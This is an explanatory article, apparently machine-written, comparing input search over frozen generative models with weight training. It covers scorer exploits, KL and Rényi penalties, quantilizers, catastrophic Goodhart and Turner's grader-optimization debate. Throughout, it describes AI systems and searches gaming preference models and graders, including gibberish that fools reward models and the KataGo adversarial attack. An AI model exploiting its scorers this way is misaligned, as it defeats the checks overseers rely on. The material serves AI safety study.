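# Optimizing a model's conditioning input instead of its weights, and the exploits this finds

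## Conditioning inputs, scorers and two ways to raise a score

Input search raises the score of a trained AI model's output by changing the input and leaving the model unchanged. An engineer who wants better answers from a chatbot can retrain it, which changes the billions of numbers that make it up, or look for better instructions to place before each question. Either way, the engineer needs an automatic way to score the answers, usually a second model. The second model makes mistakes, and a search for high scores will find some of them. Researchers disagree about whether input search finds fewer of these mistakes than retraining does.

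### Generative models and their conditioning inputs

A generative model produces new items that resemble its training data. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) explains this with pictures of horses. Many pictures of a horse are plausible, and no single one is best, so the textbook describes them with a probability distribution in which more realistic horses have higher probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until its distribution is close to that of the data. The model then generates a picture by drawing a sample from its distribution.

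Language models fit the same description. They build a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. High probability under such a model means that a text is typical (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), but typical text can be false.

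Conditioning a model means sampling from only part of its distribution, such as the pictures that would have the caption "cat". The usual notation is p(y | c), the probability of output y given the conditioning input c. A conditioning input is anything a trained model receives at run time that selects which outputs it produces. The most familiar is a text prompt, such as a request for a brown horse on a snowy hillside.

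A soft prompt conditions a language model with vectors instead of words. The model normally starts by converting each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a soft prompt supplies vectors directly at that point. Vectors can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can tune them by moving each number slightly in whichever direction improves the result. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) put tuned vectors in front of mathematics problems and used different sets of vectors to produce different styles of solution from the same model.

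Models that act in an environment take other inputs, such as return targets and latent goals. A return target is the total reward that a model should achieve. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model trained on records of people playing the Atari game Breakout. If the user enters a high score, the model imitates the play of people who score that high. A latent goal is a vector that represents a task. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) worked with an agent on a 9×9 grid, where different vectors send the agent to different regions.

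Image generators have two more conditioning inputs, the starting noise and a guidance signal. Most image generators start from an array of random pixels and remove noise step by step until a picture remains. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different image. At each step, the guidance signal pushes the image towards the condition. This signal can be, for instance, the gradient of a separate classifier that recognizes horses, as *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) describes.

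### Scorers and exploits

A scorer is whatever produces the number that the optimization is meant to raise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main types used for language models. Preference models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. AI judges are language models that compare answers in place of people. Verifiers are programs, such as a checker for the final answer to a sum or a set of tests for code. For images, the score can be a classifier's confidence that the image shows a cat.

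Each scorer stands in for a quality that nobody can compute directly. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented working. A preference model is fitted to human choices, and the fit can be imprecise. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one on English summaries and found that it matched the human choice 72.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

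If a scorer overrates all outputs by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to separate miscalibration from the errors that optimization can use. Harmful errors change the ranking. An exploit is an input or output that raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

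The Alignment Forum post gives a simple example, which starts with any image and adjusts its pixels to make an image classifier's "cat" score as high as possible. The result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat, but the classifier labels it "cat" with high confidence. The image is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the classifier learned from, so training included no check of how the classifier would behave on it.

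### The two optimization problems

Write s(y) for the score of output y, and θ for the weights of the generator. Weight training keeps the inputs as they come and looks for better weights:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid c)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Input search keeps the weights at their trained values θ₀ and looks for a better input:

$$\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

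The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over outputs drawn from the model. A frozen model is one whose weights stay unchanged while someone optimizes something else.

Optimizing a conditioning input and optimizing weights can use nearly all the same methods. Xu and colleagues tuned their soft prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers normally apply to weights. For each mathematics problem, the frozen model wrote several solutions, a verifier scored each final answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm adjusted the vectors to make the better solutions more likely. They added a second reward for keeping the sets of vectors distinct. The two problems differ in how many numbers there are to adjust. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) tuned soft prompts of up to 20 vectors. By Aboulalaâ's figures, a token's vector in a large language model has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, so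 a 20-vector prompt has at most 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a billion to a trillion weights.

Another difference is that the verifier in Xu and colleagues' experiment checks the solution to the problem and never receives the soft prompt. A searched input that the scorer never receives can raise the score only through the frozen model's outputs.

How hard to search is a separate choice. Gradient descent suits soft prompts and latent goals. Text prompts come in whole words, so a program has to propose changes, try them and keep the ones that help. Bagot and colleagues tried both approaches on their task vectors. Gradient-based search through the frozen networks gave unstable results, which they suspect came mainly from overestimates in the networks' predictions. Drawing vectors at random and keeping the best few worked well enough. The environment was tiny, but their explanation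 fits the general worry that a more powerful optimizer is better at finding errors.

Ordinary use of a conditioned model involves neither problem. Someone who asks for a Breakout score of 100 and lets the model play has fixed the condition in advance and isn't searching for a higher-scoring one. Trying fifty targets and keeping the one the scorer rates best is input search, even if that target is again 100. Rewriting a prompt by hand until a judge's score goes up is also input search. Drawing many images from one prompt and keeping the top-scored one is a search over starting noise, although Wahi classes this as a separate method.

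A condition fixed in advance cannot drift towards a scorer's mistakes, but mistakes can still enter through the training data. A model trained on text labelled with human ratings, and then asked for highly rated text, will reproduce some of what fooled the raters. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, another Alignment Forum post, argues for this kind of conditioning over reinforcement learning but acknowledges this problem, and adds that the effect grows as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

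### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

Both methods change the distribution of outputs, and the standard measure of the change is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). The starting point is the base distribution: the outputs that the model produces, with their probabilities, before any optimization. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

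The KL divergence between two output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a chatbot gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and a search then finds an instruction that makes the split even. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the original distribution is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51. An instruction that makes every answer long gives a larger divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The divergence is large when a rare output becomes common, and infinite when an output that had zero probability becomes possible.

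The order of the two distributions matters. Measured the other way round, the move to an even split comes to 0.37 instead of 0.51. The number also doesn't measure quality, so it is the same whether the long answers are more helpful than the short ones or only score higher because the scorer rewards length.

Training a model's weights on human preferences usually penalizes this quantity. In the standard objective, which Wang and colleagues set out, the developer maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β is a number the developer picks. With β at 1, the all-long chatbot would have to gain more than 2.30 points of average score to outweigh the penalty. Input search could include the same penalty but doesn't by default, and Xu and colleagues left it out because they wanted the outputs to vary. Limits on the prompt itself are no substitute because,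 as Wahi notes, one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may hardly change it.

### Two places where things can go off-distribution

Input search always involves a trained model, the generator. The scorer is either a plain program, such as an answer checker, or a second model trained on its own data. The generator can receive an input unlike anything in its training data. Soft prompts are the clearest example, because their vectors can occupy regions of the embedding space that, according to *The Geometry of Prompting*, no natural-language input can reach. Another example is a return target higher than any score in its training records.

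A learned scorer can receive outputs unlike the ones it learned to rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes how people rate answers from one distribution, the optimized model then produces answers from another, and stronger optimization widens the gap between the two. The book is describing model training, but the same applies to any method that shifts the outputs.

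An input can be unusual for the generator without the output being unusual for the scorer, and the reverse can also happen. According to the post on online generative modeling, DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, still produced normal-looking pictures when users typed gibberish into it. The gibberish was unusual input for the generator, but the pictures would have been ordinary input for an image classifier. In the reverse case, a user might ask a multilingual chatbot to summarize an English article in German. The request is routine for the chatbot, but if the scorer was trained on English summaries, the German summary is unlike its training data.

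LeVine and colleagues measured roughly this. When they translated the summaries in their test set into French, Spanish and German but left the source texts in English, the preference model's agreement with human choices fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating only the source texts lowered agreement by just two points. They tested one small preference model from 2023, so the exact figures will not carry over to current models. The asymmetry is still evidence against relying on a sensible-looking question to keep a scorer reliable.

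A strange output is not always an exploit, though. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, gave random strings of tokens to a preference model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The strings scored −3.4 on average, far below the +17.5 average for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. They then trained an attacking model to produce gibberish that the scorer rated highly. Its output averaged +43.8, and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. The scorer therefore gave most gibberish low scores, and the high-scoring kind appeared only when a model was trained to produce it. That training changed the attacking model's weights and used no KL penalty. The result shows that such outputs exist for a leading scorer, but not whether a search over a frozen model's inputs would find them.

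In principle, freezing the weights rules out very few outputs. Wahi points out that a standard language model gives every permitted finite string some positive probability, however small, so a frozen model can already produce the gibberish that fools a preference model. The practical questions are whether some input makes that gibberish common and whether a search of realistic size would find that input. People who trust the frozen model expect its training to keep outputs ordinary under almost any input, which would limit the exploits a search can reach. Their critics expect the scorer's mistakes to steer a hard enough search towards the inputs where this fails, so that freezing the weights only changes how the search reaches the exploits.

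## The view that conditioning a frozen model is safer than training it for reward

In a 2022 Alignment Forum post on online generative modeling, Sam Marks contrasts the jumbled image produced by optimizing pixels for a classifier's "cat" score with the normal cat that a generative model produces on request. Marks expects the same difference between agents. An agent that optimizes the world for a formula would produce a very strange world that scores well, while an agent built from a generative model and asked for a high score should act like a person who gets high scores.

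Conditioning a frozen model would be safer than training it for reward because human demonstrations carry information that the score leaves out. If the people who recorded the demonstrations never knocked over a vase, because they knew that nobody wants broken vases, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score ignores vases. It is also unlikely to cheat the scoring system if the people in the data didn't. The model also learns from recordings instead of trial and error, so it breaks nothing during training. The drawback is that it can do about as well as the best people in its data but not much better.

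Charlie Steiner, who wrote the other Alignment Forum post in favour of conditioning, applies the idea to language models. These are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's weights so that its output scores well with a preference model. Steiner would instead put a human rating at the front of each training text and later prompt the model with a high one. RLHF removes variation that lowers the score, whereas the conditioned model is still trained to reproduce the whole range of highly rated text, which helps a user who wants several different suggestions. The user can also prompt with a rating that people regularly achieve, which should exploit the raters less than prompting with the highest possible rating. Steiner concedes that the conditioned model has a harder prediction problem and tends to perform worse, and doesn't think either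 method is clearly better for agents that act in the real world.

Both arguments compare weight training with ordinary use of a conditioned model, and neither covers input search. If a program tries thousands of captions and keeps the one the classifier scores highest, the classifier's mistakes again influence the choice. This is the core of researcher Alex Turner's case against searching over inputs.

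### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks describes three ways to condition on high reward and doesn't consider them equally safe. The simplest is to set a fixed target, such as a Breakout score of 100. The agent then behaves like a satisficer, aiming for a result that is good enough.

The second way, which Marks prefers, is to ask for a percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the 95th. This is a version of a quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(y) ≥ 0 is some harm that the score ignores, P₀ is the base distribution and P is the quantilizer's, then

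$$\sum_y P(y)\,c(y)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_y P_0(y)\,c(y)$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times, as MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. But how much harm the guarantee allows depends on the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a top-1% quantilizer based on their behavior may cause one in every 10,000.

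Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the idea in three simple games whose scores left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, the reinforcement learning agents did well on the flawed score and badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them. A top-1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The quantilizers only approximated the distribution that the theory describes, which may explain some of these weaker results. Carey also showed that the guarantee fails if the score can underrate actions without limit, because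 a quantilizer may then discard actions that are far better than they look.

The third way is exponential weighting, which multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of its score. A return-conditioned model can do this by drawing a target score R with probability proportional to P₀(R)·exp(R), where P₀(R) is how often that score occurs in the training data, and then generating an output conditioned on R. Marks is more nervous about this method because an output with a very high score becomes likely even if it was very rare in the data.

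### Why exponential weighting matches a KL penalty

Exponential weighting gives exactly the distribution that maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, which is the standard objective for training on human preferences. Let s(y) be the score and β the size of the penalty, and define

$$P^*(y)=\frac{P_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y P_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(P\*(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any distribution P, the P₀ terms cancel:

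$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[s(y)]-\beta\,D(P\,\|\,P_0)\;=\;\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P. The second is never positive and is zero only when P equals P\*, so P\* is the unique best distribution.

The chatbot gives long answers 10% of the time. If the scorer rates them one point higher than short ones, the best distribution has 23% long answers when β is 1 and 86% when β is 0.25. With no penalty, every answer is long. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove the equivalence and describe the unpenalized case as distribution collapse, in which the model produces only its highest-scoring outputs. They interpret the penalized case as Bayesian updating, with the base distribution as the prior and the score as the evidence.

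A frozen model conditioned by exponential weighting gives the same outputs, including the same exploits, as a model trained to the optimum of the penalized objective. This equivalence removes much of the contrast between conditioning and RLHF. Buck (2022), in the discussion under *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, used it to argue that reinforcement learning isn't worse in general. Which method goes more wrong at a given score depends on how the scorer's errors relate to true quality. The case for conditioning therefore depends on using fixed targets and percentiles, which don't favour an output more and more as its score rises.

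### One faulty sentence in a million

LawrenceC, a commenter on Buck's post, gave an example in which the difference is enormous. In the example, a model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence that the scorer mistakenly rates at 100,000. All of these sentences are equally likely at the start.

Conditioning on a score above 99 leaves 10,000 ordinary sentences and the faulty one. The model therefore produces the faulty sentence about once in 10,000 draws, and its ordinary sentences score 99.5 on average.

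Under a KL penalty, the faulty sentence has weight exp(100,000/β). The ordinary sentences together have a weight of about 1,000,000 × exp(50/β), because β turns out to be large enough that only their average score matters. The two weights are equal when 99,950/β = ln(1,000,000) = 13.816, so β is about 7,235. With any smaller penalty, the faulty sentence makes up more than half of all outputs. At this penalty, the average score of the ordinary sentences rises by only their variance divided by β, which is 833/7,235, or about 0.12.

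| Method | Share of outputs that are faulty | Average score of ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1 in 1,000,001 | 50 |
| Condition on a score above 99 | about 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 21,700 | about 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| KL penalty, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.08 |
| KL penalty, β = 7,235 | 50% | 50.12 |
| KL penalty, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.17 |

Any value of β that gives good ordinary sentences also gives the faulty one nearly every time. LawrenceC offered the example as an exception to Buck's claim and noted that it depends on leaving the huge score in place. If the developer caps all scores at 100 and sets β to 1, the ordinary sentences average 99 and the faulty one appears about once in 10,000 draws, which is almost the same result as conditioning. Conditioning also fails if the user asks for a score above 100, because the model can then produce only the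 faulty sentence.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty fails in this example because it increases very little when one rare output becomes fairly common. Producing the faulty sentence 1% of the time gives a divergence of about 0.08 and adds about 1,000 points to the average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result.

The score is treated as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

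The proof uses a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Since those outputs each score at least t, they add roughly c or more to the average. Suppose the probability of exceeding t was originally 1/t³ and c is 10. With t at 1,000, the divergence is about 0.15. With t at a million, it is about 0.0003, and the gain is still at least about 10. The divergence shrinks towards zero because the original probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. If that probability had been e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would have approached 10 instead.

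When the error in the score is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, the extra score can come entirely from error. The model then scores extremely well and stays close to the base distribution in KL divergence, but its outputs are no better on average than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it.

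Conditioning on scores above a threshold has the same weakness when the threshold rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs above the threshold falls back to that of the base distribution. Nearly all of the very highest scores are then due to error. This supports Steiner's preference for conditioning on ratings that people regularly achieve, but not conditioning on extreme ones.

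If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, then in theory weakening the KL penalty in RLHF raises true quality without limit. The two open preference models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The best token string they found in a search for high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, and this would raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they searched only a tiny part of the possible strings, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

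Developers can also change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced KL with Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,P_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\sum_y P_0(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For α above 1, the power heavily penalizes making any single output much more likely than before. They proved that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average score, for a broad family of heavy tails. They then repeated the gibberish attack on a leading preference model, this time with penalties, and had a second preference model rate the decoded text. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept climbing while the second model's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalty, both scores rose and levelled off. The second model also makes mistakes, so the experiment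 measures agreement between the two models better than it measures the quality of the text.

As α goes to infinity, a limit on Rényi divergence becomes a cap on how many times more likely any output can get, which is the quantilizer's 1/q bound. In theory, weight training can therefore have the same kind of protection as a quantilizer, because the protection comes from the cap and not from freezing the weights. The same protection extends to a simple form of input search, in which n outputs are drawn from a frozen model and the best is kept. This makes any one output at most n times as likely, and Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that the average score grows slowly with n.

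### Whether training breaks useful correlations

The commenter davidad gave another reason to prefer selection, one that doesn't depend on extreme errors. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with the facts. Selecting impressive answers from a frozen model relies on that correlation. Reinforcement learning can break that correlation by strengthening whatever makes an answer look impressive.

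Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, made a toy model of this in the same discussion. One part of the model produces content that is both true and persuasive, a second produces only truth, and a third produces only persuasion. If the parts have equal weight, average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, and equal random variation, outputs average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Selecting outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 raises their average truth to 1.17. Training that can only change the weights of the parts would put all the weight on the third, which also reaches a persuasiveness of 2 but averages 0 for truth.

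Paul Christiano replied that this model cannot represent the distribution that selection produces, and that with a KL penalty, only such a limit on the model can create the gap. Marks agreed that the limit matters and put little weight on the example, partly because under it, picking the best of many samples should cause no trouble, but in practice it does. Erik Jenner, another commenter, suspected that selection looks safe mainly because nobody selects very hard. The toy model shows that training can break a useful correlation, but it gives no reason to think that training usually does.

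### New inputs and repeated training

Marks presents the safety case as argument sketches that need testing, and lists several ways it could fail. A generative model might behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Marks counts DALL-E 2's normal pictures from gibberish prompts as weak evidence against this, and experiments with return targets higher than any in the training data test it more directly. The model could also represent human behaviour in a way nobody expects, so that a small internal change shifts its actions in an odd direction. Harmful behaviour might be statistically close to good behaviour, in which case staying near the training data wouldn't prevent it. Generative modeling also doesn't rule out a model that behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal.

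The most serious difficulty comes from online training, Marks's own proposal for making these agents more capable. The agent acts, adds its results to its training data and learns to imitate the new mixture, so the target percentile refers to higher and higher scores. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason for concern is that the factor of 20 in their bound multiplies with each round.

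Suppose the model in the million-sentence example always produces the top 5% of its training distribution and is then retrained only on those outputs. The faulty sentence makes up 0.002% of outputs in the first round, then 0.04%, 0.8% and 16%, and in the fifth round it is the only output. Marks suggests keeping half of the training data human-made, which in this example would delay that outcome by one round.

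Marks hopes that new behaviour will appear slowly enough for people to give it negative feedback. Here people would have a reasonable chance of seeing the faulty sentence by the fourth round, when it accounts for about one output in six. They would also have to recognize that it is faulty, which is harder if it scores well because it deceives people.

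## The view that searching over inputs makes the scorer a target

Alex Turner argued in 2022 against AI agents that search for highly rated plans. He didn't write about prompts, so applying his argument to input search extends it.

### Turner's argument about plans and graders

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor looks for the plan with the highest estimate.

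The grader's estimates contain errors, so a plan can score highest because it is good or because the grader overrates it. The more plans the actor compares, the more the grader tends to overrate the one it chooses, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one diamond. The grader then overrates the chosen plan by 1.5 diamonds on average when the actor compares 10 plans, and by 4.9 when it compares a million.

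The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. Even among 10²⁰ plans, normally distributed errors would inflate the winner's rating by only about nine diamonds. The greater danger is that long plans can disrupt the grading itself. Turner imagines a grader made up of people who consider each plan for 5,000 years. He argues that some long sequence of actions would impair their judgement and make them return a huge number, and that an exhaustive search would choose it over every plan that really makes diamonds. His argument depends more on the existence of such plans than on the number of possible plans, and he doesn't prove that they exist.

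He also tells a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to value hard work, and in the other he wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. At first both boys study. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. Once the boy is far more intelligent, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his mental model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has found an error in his own prediction of her ratings, without tampering with his real mother.

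### Which designs the argument rules out

Turner calls this pattern grader optimization and defines it as a design in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader optimizer, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

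The definition also excludes ordinary training with a grader. If developers reward an AI whenever it touches a diamond, it may come to want diamonds rather than high ratings. Turner therefore objects to what a finished system searches for, whereas Marks and Steiner were mainly worried about training.

Turner thinks the argument rules out agents that take whichever action a human overseer would approve of most, if an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of text. It also rules out agents that maximize the rating of an imaginary ideal judge, and searches that score every plan with a formula written by people. He makes an exception for agents with only a few possible actions. A grader that gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to all others is also safe, but it can't be used to find a plan that its designers didn't already know.

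Turner doesn't expect better graders to solve the problem. He is about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Adding a rule against suspicious plans only helps if the rule is right about every plan the actor might find. He also doubts that quantilizers would help, because it's unclear which base distribution they should use, and a random sample of all possible plans might contain few good ones. Marks's proposal addresses this because a model trained on human behaviour supplies a much better base distribution than random plans.

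### From plans to conditioning inputs

When the argument is applied to input search, a conditioning input replaces the plan, the search program replaces the actor and the scorer replaces the grader. The space is again enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The search program has no desires or mental model of the scorer, and it needs neither, because it only has to keep the inputs that score best.

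The frozen model makes a difference, because it turns each input into a distribution of outputs. Take the faulty sentence from the earlier example, which the scorer mistakenly rates at 100,000 while ordinary sentences score at most 100. If an input produces the faulty sentence with probability p and its other outputs average m points, its expected score is

$$100{,}000\,p+(1-p)\,m$$

If p is 1%, the faulty sentence contributes 1,000 points. The search would therefore choose this input over any input that produces only ordinary sentences, however good they are. If its other outputs average 50 points, this input still wins whenever the faulty sentence appears in more than about one output in 2,000.

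The winning input can therefore look fine in a quick check. If 1% of its outputs are flawed, someone who reads 20 of them has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The calculation doesn't show that any input can raise the faulty sentence's probability to 1%. The sentence starts at one in a million in the example, so an input would have to make it 10,000 times as likely. Capping scores at 100 also helps, because a 1% chance of the faulty sentence then adds at most one point, which gives the search little push towards it. But an input that produced the faulty sentence every time would still score 100. Turner similarly expects many bad plans to get the maximum rating when ratings are bounded.

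### Whether a grader adds a separate difficulty

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the argument matters for agents that search a large space of plans. But he doubted that it favours designs without a grader, because people have to give any useful AI a goal and may instil the wrong one. The mother might try to raise a boy who values hard work and get one who values difficult challenges, so he signs up for harder and harder courses and his marks fall. Developers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for it, and end up with an AI that makes pictures.

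Shah thinks these failures and the exploitation of a grader both happen because people can't evaluate an AI's plans accurately. Developers who could evaluate plans well enough to instil the right goal would also have a good grader. A grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes.

Turner replied that goals tolerate small errors in a way that graders don't. One student may care slightly more about marks and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. But a single plan with a wildly inflated rating can make a grader optimizer go completely wrong. An agent that wants diamonds can also make mistakes, but it has no reason to look for plans that fool it. If it understands its own weaknesses, it will avoid ways of searching that are likely to turn up such plans.

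Charles Foster, a commenter who took Turner's side, added that developers of a grader optimizer have to give the actor the intended goal and also build a grader that the actor can't exploit. Without a grader, only the goal has to be right. Shah accepted this as a reason to prefer designs without a grader, but not a decisive one if better evaluation would solve both problems. Foster eventually agreed that the answer wasn't obvious, though he still found direct goals more promising. Shah leaned towards grader optimizers for tasks where people don't yet know what they want.

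Turner's own design made the distinction harder to draw. He sketched a program that repeatedly generates five changes to a plan and adopts one if it increases the predicted number of diamonds. Shah asked why this didn't count as grader optimization. Turner admitted he had no satisfactory definition, but said it matters how the program learned to generate plans. In his view, a planner that learned by making diamonds will suggest plans about diamonds, while one that learned by getting high ratings will suggest ways to fool the grader.

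This answer partly supports light use of a frozen model. If a model writes five answers to an ordinary prompt and a scorer picks the best, the model hasn't learned to fool the scorer, provided that its earlier training didn't use the same scorer. A long prompt search offers less protection because each round builds on the prompts that scored well in the last one, so the proposals increasingly reflect the scorer's mistakes.

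### Simple and static graders

Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change, ignore warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and face a huge range of possible plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded examples, and losing a few of them would barely affect it. Byrnes also argued that replacing the grader with a direct goal only hides the conflict. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, a plan the AI considers a clever way to make diamonds will look like an exploit to the programmer.

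After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he meant systems whose main or only aim is a high rating, not every system that contains a grader. He had already rejected the idea of improving the actor and the grader together. He saw no reason a grader should become harder to fool as both improve, since a smarter actor would also understand the grader better.

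Byrnes's description fits many input searches, in which the scorer is a single fixed model. Developers could instead collect the highest-scoring outputs after each round, have people rate them, and retrain the scorer. This should remove mistakes that people can recognize. It works less well if the search finds new mistakes faster than people can correct them, or if the outputs fool the raters too.

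### Helper models as targets

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made a related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making an AI system safe use a second model, called a helper, to train or check it. FAR.AI assumes that the helper has weaknesses and asks whether the main system has the ability and the incentive to exploit them. The incentive is strongest when developers optimize the main system for the helper's output.

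The paper subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning against a learned preference model. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitating human demonstrations, because that training rewards the model for matching the data rather than for getting a high score from another model. A tool that only audits the finished system also gets a low-to-medium rating. By the same reasoning, the frozen model in an input search may have come from fairly safe training, but the search creates a strong incentive to exploit the scorer.

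This suggests keeping a second scorer out of the search and using it only to check the winning input. FAR.AI warns that such checks lose value with repeated use. If a developer keeps searching until an input passes the check, the second scorer has become part of the search. Researchers have the same problem when they keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test set. Using several scorers helps only if their mistakes differ, and inputs that fool one model often fool others.

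### How much search an exploit needs

Finding a model's mistake can take much less computing power than training the model. FAR.AI describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. Giving KataGo more time to look ahead stopped one early attack but not a later one, which still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. A member of the team also learned to use the strategy by hand and, after a few practice games, often beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program.

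The experiment shows that a fixed and very capable model can have weaknesses that take little compute to find. It does not show that prompts for a frozen model can exploit a preference model's weaknesses, because the researchers changed the attacker's weights and Go has no scorer of the kind used in input search.

In a trial-and-error search, the rarity of the exploit matters most. Suppose a program tries 1,000 prompts, draws 100 outputs from each and keeps the prompt with the best average. If the faulty sentence has a one-in-a-million chance under every prompt, the program has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If it appears, that prompt's average jumps to over 1,000 and the prompt wins by luck, although it is no more likely than the others to produce the sentence. Drawing new outputs from the winner would probably reveal the fluke. If one of the prompts produces the sentence 1% of the time,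 the program has a 63% chance of seeing it in that prompt's 100 draws, and the prompt it then keeps is a genuine exploit.

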